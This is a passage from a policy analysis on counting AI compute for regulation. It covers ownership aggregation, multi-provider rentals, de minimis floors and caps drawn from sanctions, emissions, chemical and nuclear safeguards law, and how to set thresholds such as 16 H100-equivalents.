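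Longer periods catch slower training runs but also more ordinary customers. Over 180 days, 130 H100s in constant use reach the same 23,400 chip-days. The customer might be training a model or running a finished one for a customer-service chatbot, and the provider's billing records look much the same in both cases. A drafter who lengthens the period should treat the total as a reason to ask the customer how it is using the chips, not as proof of a large training run.

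### The 50 per cent rule

Sanctions law is clearer than the November rule about when to group a company with its owners. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and companies whose property Americans must block. Under its August 2014 guidance, if blocked persons own 50% or more of a company, directly or indirectly, the same restrictions apply to that company even if it is not on the list.

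OFAC adds the shares of separate blocked owners together. If one owns 30% of a company and another owns 20%, the company is blocked, even if the two owners have nothing to do with each other. OFAC also follows ownership through chains of companies. If a blocked person owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, both companies are blocked, although the person's financial stake in B is only 25%. But OFAC counts ownership, not control, so a company is not automatically blocked if a blocked person owns 49% of it and picks its managers.

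The Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for exports, the Affiliates Rule, on 30 September 2025. It extends licence requirements to foreign companies at least 50% owned by parties on certain restricted lists, chiefly the Entity List of companies that the government considers a security risk. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that some listed companies had got around the restrictions by trading through affiliates with other names.

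The Affiliates Rule is currently suspended. The suspension was first set to run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security extended it through 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), Dechert expects the requirements to return after that date unless the bureau acts again. The rule's future may depend more on trade negotiations than on its merits, since Washington originally agreed to suspend it in return for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals.

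Exporters also have conflicting advice about what to do during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says the duty to investigate certain warning signs about ownership still applies. Lowenstein Sandler described the original suspension as covering all of the rule's changes, which is hard to reconcile with that advice. The suspension does not affect the remote-access rule, which has its own test of ultimate parents.

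If a percentage rule treated companies from restricted countries the way OFAC treats blocked persons, it would cover the Singaporean customer with two 30% Chinese owners, because restricted owners would hold 60% of it. But OFAC's rule only passes a legal status from owners to the companies they own, and doesn't add up what those companies have. To count computing power, officials would also have to assign each company to a group and add up the group's chips.

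Joint ventures make it harder to add up chips by owner. If two developers each own half of a company with 1,000 H100s, the regulator could assign 500 to each developer or all 1,000 to both. Dividing the chips gives the right national total, but it understates what either developer could use if the partners took turns. It is safer to count all 1,000 for each developer when comparing its total with a threshold, but the regulator should count them only once in a census of chips.

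### Customers who use several providers

Many developers rent compute from several cloud companies for ordinary reasons. One provider may not have enough chips, another may be cheaper, and using several protects the developer if one fails. Each provider sees only the compute it supplies, so a rule that adds up compute by customer requires information from more than one company. It also requires a way to deal with customers who split their work to stay below a threshold.

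To add up a customer's use, a provider first has to know the customer's legal name and ultimate parent, and whether the customer is renting on behalf of someone else. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it seems never to have finalised the proposal. Katten recommend that data centres affected by the November rule screen customers' owners, obtain statements about intended use, and keep contractual rights to audit and suspend. These precautions are sensible for a single provider, but they don't reveal what the customer rents from other providers.

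The providers could report to an authority that adds up each customer's compute across all of them. If two providers each report that the same customer rents 400 H100s, the authority can see that the customer rents 800 in total. Each provider would have to report well before its own share reaches the threshold, because otherwise the authority would see neither share. The reports also need a common way to identify companies. Finance already uses one, the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code whose record can include a company's direct and ultimate parents.

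The authority would also have to avoid counting resold capacity twice. If a large cloud company rents 400 H100s to a reseller, which rents them to a developer, the cloud company and the reseller might both report the same chips. The simplest solution is for only the company that deals with the final user to report the use, and for the cloud company to identify the reseller as an intermediary.

Alternatively, providers could exchange information directly. American banks may do this under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects them from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. Under section 314(a), the authorities can ask banks whether they have accounts or transactions involving a named suspect. Because both arrangements begin with a suspicion, similar rules for cloud providers would help an investigator who already had a particular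 customer in mind, but would probably miss a customer that no single provider had reason to suspect.

An offence modelled on structuring would cover customers who knowingly divide a run to avoid a reporting or licensing duty. American export rules already prohibit transactions made with intent to evade them. It is less clear whether that prohibition covers a restricted company that rents from two unlinked data centres, each of which lawfully stays below 12 million TPP. A new rule meant to cover that case should include it explicitly. The experience with cash seizures is a reason to require evidence of intent beyond the division itself, such as internal messages or false statements to a provider. Otherwise, any developer that compared prices and hired two suppliers would have reason to worry.

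### Privacy, trade secrets and small providers

American banks file around 20 million cash reports a year, and these cover many private individuals. Reports on large rentals of AI chips would involve far fewer people. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 400 H100s for a year costs about $7 million, so nearly all customers of that size are organisations. A report also needs only the customer's name and parent company, the number of chips and the dates. The privacy objection becomes much stronger if the authority asks for the customer's data or code, or for a description of what the model is being trained to do.

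Commercial secrecy is a bigger concern. A rival that learns a start-up has suddenly tripled its rented capacity may infer that a new model is coming. Some of the largest cloud companies develop their own models and so compete with their customers, which is a strong argument against letting providers exchange customer lists. An authority that collected the reports could keep them confidential and contact a provider only about its own customer. But its database would be valuable to foreign intelligence services and competitors, and a leak would expose the plans of the whole industry.

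Under the November rule, a provider with fewer than 758 H100s in total can't exceed 12 million TPP on any reading, unless its data centre is linked to others. Adding up across providers would remove this easy defence for small providers, because even 300 chips matter if the customer rents 500 somewhere else. A small provider would have to identify its customers' parent companies without the compliance department that a large cloud company already has. If it failed to do so, it could also lose access to future hardware, because chip sellers have to ask about its customer checks.

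Most of this burden comes from asking providers to work out things the customer already knows. The customer could instead sign a statement naming its ultimate parent and anyone it is renting for, with penalties for lying, much as buyers would have certified their purchases under the AI Diffusion Rule. The provider would forward the statement with the number of chips and the rental dates, and the authority would add up the rentals. Even the smallest provider would still have to verify that the customer exists and that the parent it names is real.

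## Deciding what is too small to count

If a provider with 300 chips has to identify its customers' parent companies, a drafter must also decide whether a provider with 30 chips, or three, has to do the same. Laws in other fields treat small amounts more leniently in several ways, which people often confuse. A floor leaves small units out of a sum. A lighter duty keeps small holders in the system but requires less of them. Materiality sets how much error an auditor will accept in a reported total.

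A drafter who writes only that "small amounts are exempt" could mean any of three things. Suppose a rule covers anyone with more than 100 H100s, and a university has 105, with 95 in one hall and two in each of five laboratories. With a floor of four chips per room, the laboratories' chips aren't counted, so the total is 95 and the rule doesn't apply. With a lighter duty for holders of up to 200, the rule applies, but the university files a one-page form instead of receiving inspectors. With a materiality level of 5%, an auditor who finds 108 chips instead of the reported 105 can still approve the report.

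### The boilers of one factory

The EU's carbon market uses all of them. The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003) requires large industrial plants to hold a permit, report their greenhouse gas emissions and hand in an allowance for every tonne. The current version, consolidated in March 2024 (European Union, 2024), covers a plant that burns fuel if its total rated thermal input exceeds 20 MW. Rated thermal input is the rate at which equipment can take in energy as fuel. The operator adds up the inputs of boilers, dryers, engines and other burners, but leaves out any unit under 3 MW.

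A food factory might have two 8 MW boilers, a 3.5 MW dryer and four 2.5 MW heaters:

- all units: (2 × 8) + 3.5 + (4 × 2.5) = 29.5 MW
- units of 3 MW or more: (2 × 8) + 3.5 = 19.5 MW

The factory stays outside the system. If it replaces one heater with a 3 MW model, the sum rises to 22.5 MW and the factory needs a permit. The permit must cover every unit that burns fuel, including the three remaining small heaters, because the floor is used only to decide whether the law covers the factory. The factory therefore has to report on 30 MW.

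A compute rule should require any holder above the threshold to list its small rooms too. The holder already keeps records, so listing them takes little extra work and gives the regulator a complete total.

The 3 MW floor would work badly for compute. It is 15% of the 20 MW threshold, so seven units just below it could burn more than 20 MW of fuel and add nothing to the sum. Few factories would want seven small boilers in place of two large ones, since each needs its own burner, flue and maintenance. But engineers routinely link small AI servers together. If the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which has a threshold of 16 H100s, also had a 15% floor (2.4 H100s) for each machine, fifty workstations with two H100s each would count as zero.

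The factory also shows how a lighter duty works. Natural gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 30 MW running for the equivalent of 4,000 full hours a year would emit 24,000 tonnes. A member state may take a plant out of the trading system if it has reported less than 25,000 tonnes in each of the last three years and has a rated thermal input below 35 MW. But the state must subject the plant to measures that cut emissions by an equivalent amount, and return it to the system if it reaches 25,000 tonnes in any year, so someone must keep measuring its emissions. Under the European Union's text, airlines that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year can instead use a standard estimating tool, which the air-traffic organisation Eurocontrol fills with its own data.

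For compute, reduced reporting for small holders is usually better than a floor below which nothing is reported. A company with 20 chips could send the regulator a short statement once a year giving their number, model and location. The regulator would then know the company exists and would notice if its 20 chips became 200.

Independent verifiers check the emissions plants report. Under the EU's verification rules, Implementing Regulation 2018/2067, errors are material if they add up to more than 5% of the total, or more than 2% at plants that emit over 500,000 tonnes a year. For the factory, 5% is 1,200 tonnes. A smaller error is also material if it could change how the authority treats the report. The operator must correct every error the verifier points out, material or not, so the threshold does not allow it to leave out 5% of its boilers.

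Percentage tolerances suit chips less well than emissions. Emissions figures come from fuel meters and laboratory samples, which are never exact, but an operator can count its chips one by one. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 2% is 2,000 chips, well over twice the number that the American export rule lets a restricted company use. An auditor could reasonably accept a 2% difference in an estimate of power use, but not 2,000 chips that nobody can locate. The tolerance has to be even smaller near a threshold. If a holder reports 990 H100s under a limit of 1,000, an undercount of 11 chips, or about 1%, means it is actually over the limit.

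The 20 MW threshold could change. The directive required the Commission to report by 31 July 2026 on whether to lower it from 2031. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would extend emissions trading to some ships between 400 and 5,000 gross tons, now excluded as too small, to put them on an equal footing with larger ones. *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System* (van Thuyne, 2026) lists ten key elements of the proposal, and a change to the 20 MW threshold for land-based plants is not among them. EU governments hope to settle their negotiating position by mid-December.

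### Fractions of a threshold

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) on industrial accidents, known as Seveso III, sets a separate threshold for each substance because a tonne of diesel and a tonne of a chemical that poisons rivers are not equally dangerous. A site's operator divides the amount of each substance by its threshold and adds the fractions. If the sum is 1 or more, the law applies, even if no single substance reaches its threshold.

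The operator does this separately for dangers to health, physical dangers such as fire, and dangers to the environment. For the environmental sum, a warehouse might hold:

- 58 tonnes of chemicals in the most toxic category for aquatic life: 58 ÷ 100 = 0.58
- 80 tonnes in the next category: 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40
- 50 tonnes of diesel for its generators: 50 ÷ 2,500 = 0.02

The sum is exactly 1.00, so the warehouse needs an accident-prevention policy and has to notify the authorities. Stricter duties, including a full safety report, begin at thresholds of 200, 500 and 25,000 tonnes. The sum is only about 0.45 when calculated with those thresholds, so these duties don't apply.

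However, the operator may be able to leave out the diesel. The European Union lets operators ignore a substance if they have no more than 2% of its threshold and keep it where it can't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. If the diesel tank stands alone on the far side of a car park, the sum falls to 0.98 and the law doesn't apply. If the tank is beside the chemical store, a diesel fire could spread to the chemicals, so the diesel counts.

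Adding fractions also works well for compute, and compute rules already do it. Under a threshold of 16 H100s, or about 51 of the slower A100s, a room with 12 H100s and 15 A100s has a sum of 12/16 + 15/51, or about 1.04, which is just over the threshold. Converting everything to H100-equivalents is the same calculation. The method works less well for combining a processing limit with a memory limit, because every chip would then count twice.

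The condition on the 2% rule is more instructive than the percentage because it makes the exclusion depend on what a small amount could do in combination with a large one. For compute, the equivalent test is whether a small group of chips works with a larger one. The count could exclude eight H100s that only run a hospital's image analysis, but it would have to include eight that generate training attempts for a cluster elsewhere.

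Separation is much harder to check for chips than for diesel. An inspector can see how far a diesel tank is from a chemical store, and the tank will probably still be there next year. A server can start working with a distant cluster after a software change, so a drafter would have to base the condition on what the chips do and ask the operator to keep records of it.

The Seveso rule also has no limit on how many substances an operator may ignore. Fifty substances, each at 2% of its threshold, would add up to 100%, yet the operator could ignore them all if each were kept where it could not start an accident elsewhere on the site. It would be hard to find fifty such places on a real site, but an operator could easily spread computing hardware across fifty rooms in fifty towns.

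### Small quantities of nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have more reason than most regulators to worry about small amounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. Most of its agreements with states follow a 1972 model that measures material in effective kilograms. For plutonium, this is the ordinary weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, which is the fraction of the uranium that is uranium-235. For natural uranium, it is the weight multiplied by 0.0001.

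| Material | Effective kilograms per kilogram | Weight equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 0.81 | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 0.04 | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 0.0025 | 400 kg |
| Natural uranium | 0.0001 | 10,000 kg |

Squaring uranium's enrichment level makes material count for much less the further it is from weapons use. This reflects the fact that low-enriched uranium needs more enrichment before anyone can make a weapon from it. There is no good reason to do the same with chips, and a linear score is safer, because three A100s can do roughly the work of one H100 as they are, if they have enough memory and a good connection.

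Reactors, enrichment plants and certain other installations are always "facilities" under the model agreement. Any other place is a facility only if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. Hospitals, universities and factories that use less are "locations outside facilities". The state still has to account for their material, but the IAEA may carry out no more than one routine inspection a year. A similarly lighter duty would suit small computing sites.

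A state can also ask the IAEA to exempt material from safeguards. The agreement limits the country's total exemption, in most cases to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium (uranium counts for less at lower enrichment), ten tonnes of natural uranium and larger amounts of less useful material. Because the limit covers the whole country, a hundred laboratories can't each exempt a kilogram. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a first bomb, so the one-kilogram limit is an eighth of that. If anyone wants to process or store exempted material with safeguarded material, safeguards must apply to it again.

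Both rules would improve a minimum threshold for counting compute. An overall limit would address compute split among fifty small rooms. The rule on storing material together could be adapted to chips, but it should apply when chips work together over a network rather than when they share a storeroom.

The IAEA's small quantities protocol is a warning against trusting small holders completely. From the 1970s, a state could sign the protocol and suspend most of the detailed safeguards rules if it had no nuclear material in a facility and its total holdings were below the exemption limits. It then didn't have to give the IAEA an initial list of its material, and the IAEA had no right to routine inspections. The IAEA therefore couldn't check whether the state had little enough material to be eligible.

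In 2005 the IAEA's board of governors called the small quantities protocol a weakness in the safeguards system and changed its standard text. A state that signs the protocol now has to submit an initial report on all its nuclear material, tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and accept inspections. A state that already has or plans a facility can't have the protocol. But an existing protocol changed only if the state agreed, and some states still hadn't agreed twenty years later. Saudi Arabia, whose protocol the board approved a few months before the reform, kept the old terms until the end of 2024, although it had been building a research reactor for years.

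A compute holder should not be able to exempt itself by saying nothing. A regulator needs at least one initial statement from the holder, a duty on the holder to report growth, and the right to inspect. It should write these requirements into the rule from the beginning, because exempt holders have little reason to give up their exemption later.

### Chemical plants and diluted mixtures

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows industry to make many chemicals that could also be used in weapons. It divides them into schedules according to risk and use, and states must declare plant sites that handle more than a threshold amount. For Schedule 2 chemicals, which have limited commercial use, the threshold is 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, it is 30 tonnes a year.

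These thresholds apply to each plant, although the declaration is for the plant site, which can contain several plants. If two plants on one site each process 0.9 tonnes of a chemical with a 1-tonne threshold, the state doesn't have to declare either. For unlisted organic chemicals, the convention also has a 200-tonne threshold that applies to the whole site. A compute rule with a threshold for each room inside a data centre would have the same gap, and it would matter more, because computers in two rooms of one building can easily work on the same model.

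The convention sets a higher threshold for inspecting a plant than for declaring it. Under Schedule 2, routine inspections begin at ten times the declaration threshold, so a plant with a 1-tonne declaration threshold faces them only above 10 tonnes. Inspectors therefore know which plants could grow large enough to inspect, while the smaller plants only have to be declared. States also look back three years when deciding what to declare, so a plant doesn't drop off the list after one slow year. The same arrangement would work for compute with hardly any changes.

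The annual amounts are less suitable for chips. A chemical company uses up most of what it handles, so the yearly quantity is a fair measure of its activity. But a chip bought three years ago is still running, and a count of this year's purchases misses it. The yearly purchase allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule had this weakness.

The convention also exempts mixtures that contain little of a listed chemical. States don't have to declare a mixture with 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or of the less dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals. For the most dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2, the exemption stops at 1%, or at 10% if the yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold. The convention's test for Schedule 2 is whether the chemical poses a risk, given its total weight and how easily it can be recovered from the mixture.

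A percentage threshold would be a bad test for computing. AI chips that use 2% of the power in a 100 MW data centre draw 2 MW, enough for 2,000 H100s. The operator doesn't have to separate them from the ordinary servers, because software can send work to them alone. It still makes sense to ask how easily someone could recover the dangerous part, and this question helps with consumer devices.

### Gaming cards, phones and cars

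Most devices that can run neural networks are not in data centres. The table gives the export-control scores of some consumer devices and how many of each are needed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents. The car computer and phone are typical recent designs, which perform 500 trillion and 35 trillion operations per second, respectively, on 8-bit numbers.

| Device | TPP | H100-equivalents | Number needed to exceed 16 |
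|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | about 6,700 | 0.42 | 38 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card | 5,285 | 0.33 | 48 |
| Car computer | 4,000 | 0.25 | 64 |
| Phone | 280 | 0.018 | 905 |

A million such cars would add up to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, close to the largest AI data centre at the end of 2025. A billion phones would add up to 18 million, about sixty times that data centre. A regulator who simply added up scores would conclude that most of the world's important computing sites are phones.

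These totals greatly overstate what the devices could do together. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so at the usual 16 bytes per parameter it can train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters by itself. Home connections are slow, phones run on batteries, and owners switch their machines off. Even the 330 machines that trained Pluralis-8B supplied less than half the compute used to train INTELLECT-1. In the convention's terms, computing power in private homes is hard to recover.

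That argument depends on the cards being in private homes. An organisation can put 200 RTX 4090s in one room and have about 67 well-connected H100-equivalents. A floor that exempts "consumer products" would leave out this room, although it has four times the hardware the treaty draft would allow without monitoring. Exempting chips that score below a threshold gives manufacturers a reason to design chips just under it. In 2023, when American export controls restricted the RTX 4090 under a threshold of 4,800 TPP, Nvidia introduced a slightly slower version for China.

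It makes more sense to look at who holds the devices and what they do with them. A rule could exempt devices that individuals own for their own use, however fast they are, because registering gamers would be intrusive and reveal almost nothing. Very few people own 38 top gaming cards, and it would be reasonable to ask those who do to register. Companies, universities and cloud providers should count consumer cards like any other chips. If thousands of individuals join one training run, the duty should fall on the coordinator, as with Covenant-72B.

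Cars are harder, because a manufacturer can change the software in all of them at once. Elon Musk has told Tesla's investors that the company's parked cars could one day run AI models for other customers. As long as the computers only drive the cars, counting them would achieve little. Once the manufacturer sells their computing power or uses it for unrelated AI work, it controls something closer to a cloud service, and its share of each car's capacity should count. The manufacturer can make that change overnight with an update, so it should have to give advance notice, much as states must now tell the IAEA when they decide to build a nuclear facility.

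The same test would work for phones. A phone that translates its owner's messages would not count, but a company that rents out idle phones for AI work would have to report the capacity it can use. Such services may matter little for training because their connections are slow. Inference needs little communication between devices, though, so a rule on the total use of finished models would have to cover them.

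### A cap on what a floor may exclude

A floor by itself doesn't limit how much compute a holder can leave out. If it excludes every site under 10 H100s, a company can leave out 9,000 H100s by putting nine at each of a thousand sites. This gives companies the same reason to divide their hardware as wind developers had to divide their projects under the one-mile rule. Lowering the floor reduces the problem but also means counting every small laboratory.

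EU rules for monitoring emissions have a better solution, which is to limit the combined emissions from minor sources. Implementing Regulation 2018/2066 lets an operator choose minor fuels and materials to estimate cautiously, but only if together they account for less than 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or less than 2% of the plant's total up to 20,000 tonnes, whichever is larger. An operator therefore can't get around the limit by having many minor fuels.

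A compute rule could limit each holder in the same way. It would let the holder leave out sites below the floor only as long as those sites together have no more than a set share of the main threshold. If T is the threshold and c is the share, the most a holder could have without exceeding the threshold is:

largest possible total = T + (c × T) = (1 + c) × T

With a share of 10%, nobody could stay below a threshold of 1,000 H100s with more than 1,100, whatever the number of sites.

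Suppose the floor leaves out sites with fewer than 10 H100s, and a company has 900 in a data centre and eight in each of 60 offices, for a total of 1,380. Without a cap, the company leaves out all the offices and reports 900. With a 10% cap, it can leave out at most 100 chips, which covers 12 offices. It must count the 384 chips in the other 48, so its total is 1,284 and the rule applies. Counting only the offices beyond the cap avoids a sudden jump in the total, since one more office adds eight chips instead of bringing back all the ones the company had left out.

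The cap should apply to the whole corporate group, and a site of any size should lose its exclusion while it works with the holder's other hardware on the same model. The choice of 10% is a judgement. It is close to the eighth of a bomb's worth of plutonium that the IAEA can exempt, but the similarity is more coincidence than evidence. A treaty that treats every small cluster as dangerous might allow nothing at all.

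A company doesn't need an exact count of the chips at its small sites to find out whether it may ignore them. If purchase records show that it never bought more than 90 AI chips for its offices, it is under a cap of 100 and doesn't need to count further. A company that can't rule out several hundred chips has to count more carefully, but the cap is meant to identify such companies.

A cap on each holder still doesn't limit the total that thousands of unrelated holders leave out. No company can calculate that total, so the regulator has to. The EU does this for its border carbon levy, which charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement. Since 2026 the levy has exempted importers of up to 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year, a threshold chosen to keep at least 99% of the emissions in the system. The European Commission must check every year whether the threshold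 still does so and change it if it is too far off.

To run such a check for compute, a regulator needs an estimate of the hardware below the floor. It could get a rough one without approaching the owners, by taking manufacturers' and distributors' national sales figures for AI chips and gaming cards and subtracting the hardware that covered holders report. Similarly, the EU's second carbon market, due to be fully operational in 2028, places its obligations on fuel suppliers because the cars, homes and small industrial plants that use the fuel are too numerous to monitor individually.

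A regulator that counts 99% of a country's compute should also set an absolute limit on the total it excludes. In a country with a million H100-equivalents, the excluded 1% is 10,000, which at half speed could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days. If the excluded total exceeds the limit, the regulator should find out who has the chips before changing the floor. If they belong to 5,000 unrelated laboratories and small firms, they are unlikely to be used together, and lowering the floor would burden all of these owners for little gain, but if a handful of companies rent most of the chips, the floor is too high.

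## Setting the threshold figure

The main threshold affects how much compute the other parts of the rule exempt. Under a 10% cap, for example, a company can leave out 100 H100s if the main threshold is 1,000, but only one if it is 16. Existing and proposed thresholds range from 16 H100s to about 100,000. The lowest is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who explain their choice in enough detail for others to check it.

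### From the harm to the hardware

A drafter can work out a figure in four steps:

1. Name the event that the rule should catch, such as a training run above a certain size.
2. Calculate how many chips could bring it about in the time available.
3. For several candidate thresholds around that number, estimate how many sites would report and what share of all compute they hold.
4. Choose the highest threshold that still catches the event. If the burden is too great, go back and name a less demanding event.

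The number of chips comes from a division:

chips = operations in the run ÷ (operations per second of one chip × share of that speed reached × seconds available)

Suppose a regulator wants to know of every site that could exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by itself within 180 days. As far as Epoch AI can tell, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, according to its *Methodology* for estimating the capacity of data centres. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so at half that speed a site would need about 650 H100s to reach the threshold in 180 days. To reach it in 30 days, the site would need about 3,900.

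The time available for training is partly a matter of judgement, but improving software puts a rough limit on it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date should not train for longer than about 11 months (1 ÷ ln 3 = 0.91 years), because starting later with better methods would produce a better model. A treaty that stopped AI research would remove this limit, since methods would no longer improve while a developer waited, and a run of several years might then be worth starting.

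The calculation also assumes that each site works alone. If a developer could plausibly use ten sites together and the rule doesn't add them up, the drafter has to divide the figure by ten. Harm from running a finished model needs a separate calculation, based mainly on memory, which gives a much lower figure. The largest openly available models would fit on about 13 H100s.

### Sixteen H100s

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, it would cap further training at 10²³ operations. Governments would have to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

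The table shows how long clusters of different sizes take to reach these limits when running at half their 8-bit speed. The last column is for the largest training runs of 2025.

| H100s | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 16 years |

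Sixteen H100s would need 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 731 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations. This agrees with the notes to the draft, where Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. They call two years "somewhat impractical" for an undeclared cluster.

The two-year estimate depends on how many bits are used for each number in training. At 16 bits, the same cluster would need four years. A cluster of newer chips with the same TPP score would need only one year at 4 bits. If training at 4 bits became routine, the treaty would lose half of its margin even if its figures stayed the same.

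The limit on further training is less well protected, since a permitted cluster could reach 10²³ operations in 73 days. Some of the strongest open models are several times too large to train fully in the memory of 16 H100s, which makes this harder. But developers can adjust only a small part of a model, which takes much less memory.

Scher and colleagues also had reasons besides training times for setting the threshold at 16 H100s. They judge that whatever such a cluster can train in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, as long as the treaty also restricts AI research. The price of 16 H100s also keeps people from crossing the threshold by accident. Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding sites may become quite difficult below 100.

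These reasons do not all support the same number. Smaller clusters are harder to detect, which supports a higher threshold, and Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 partly because lower thresholds would be increasingly infeasible. They also say it might have to fall to 8. So 16 is a compromise between what they think is safe and what they think governments could enforce. Scher and colleagues also accept that unmonitored clusters will run existing models, including large ones that fit on 13 H100s, because they assume those models are not dangerous. If they were dangerous, a threshold of 16 would already be too high.

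### The case for 64

A reader of the draft objected online that a threshold of 16 H100s is too low. The largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and had not caused a catastrophe. At 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years for such a run, or about 200 years if better methods cut the work tenfold. The reader thought it would be enough for the run to take 50 years, which gives a threshold of about 64 H100s.

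One of the drafters replied that the gap between 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁶ explains most of the disagreement, and that 8-bit training would also halve the reader's training times. The drafter's arithmetic is right. A cluster of 64 H100s could complete a prohibited run in six months, so a threshold of 64 would fit badly with a ban at 10²⁴.

But this only moves the disagreement to the ban itself. Scher and colleagues set the ban's limit slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They chose a low limit because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how large a run has to be before the result is dangerous, and because training methods may improve. Someone who is confident that the models of 2025 were harmless has no reason to accept the limit of 10²⁴ or the threshold of 16.

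The weakest part of the objection is the tenfold allowance for better methods. If methods improved threefold each year, they would exceed that allowance in about two years. After five years the improvement would be 243-fold, and 64 H100s could match the largest runs of 2025 in about a year. So even on the reader's own assumptions, the figure of 64 is safe only if research slows down or the threshold falls over time.

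### How much compute is in large sites

Public data cover mostly the largest sites. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about five times as many as the largest data centre at the end of 2025. The five largest sites by power accounted for 28% of the total.

In early December, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest could be in large data centres it hasn't found or in small ones it hasn't looked for. Epoch prioritises large sites, but warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. It also treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator. Under a rule with a narrower site boundary,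 the same buildings would count as a larger number of smaller sites.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that 13 large American data centres held about 15% of the world's compute. Epoch AI has since expanded its tracking from 13 sites to 99, so the rise from 15% to 46% doesn't show that compute is moving into large sites.

An older dataset, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), includes smaller sites, with a minimum of 1,000 H100-equivalents for recent clusters. But in early 2025 it covered only 10–20% of the computing power in such clusters, and did so very unevenly. It included 20–37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's own chips, and 43% of Meta's hardware but none of Apple's. Epoch AI now marks the dataset as deprecated. Neither dataset systematically covers recent sites with fewer than 1,000 H100s, the range in which the treaty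 draft and the American export rule set their thresholds.

Ownership is better documented than site size. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A regulator could therefore count most AI compute by covering only these five companies. But ownership figures don't show how large the companies' sites are, because a company with a million chips could keep them at one site or spread them across a hundred.

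### Compute covered and sites reporting

The table below is an illustration and not a measurement. It assumes a world total of 30 million H100-equivalents. This is close to the 32 million implied by two figures from September 2026: the 13.9 million in the copy of Epoch AI's data that Globaia (2026) published, and the coverage of 44% in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an overview of the institute's research. The division into size classes is invented, and only the largest class bears even a loose relation to the data:

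- 100 sites above 100,000, with an average of 180,000
- 250 sites between 10,000 and 100,000, with an average of 30,000
- 1,000 sites between 1,000 and 10,000, with an average of 3,000
- 12,000 sites between 16 and 1,000, with an average of 100
- 300,000 H100-equivalents in sites of 16 or fewer

The last column uses the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 estimate of about 330 hours a year for each reporting company. That estimate also included reports on AI models, so it is probably too high for a simple register of hardware.

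| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Sites reporting | Compute covered | H100-equivalents left out | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 60% | 12 million | 33,000 |
| 10,000 | 350 | 85% | 4.5 million | 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 95% | 1.5 million | 450,000 |
| 16 | 13,350 | 99% | 0.3 million | 4.4 million |

Lowering the threshold from 100,000 to 10,000 adds 250 sites and a quarter of all compute, while lowering it from 1,000 to 16 adds 12,000 sites but only 4% of all compute. Other assumptions would change the exact numbers, but the pattern would remain as long as most compute is in large sites.

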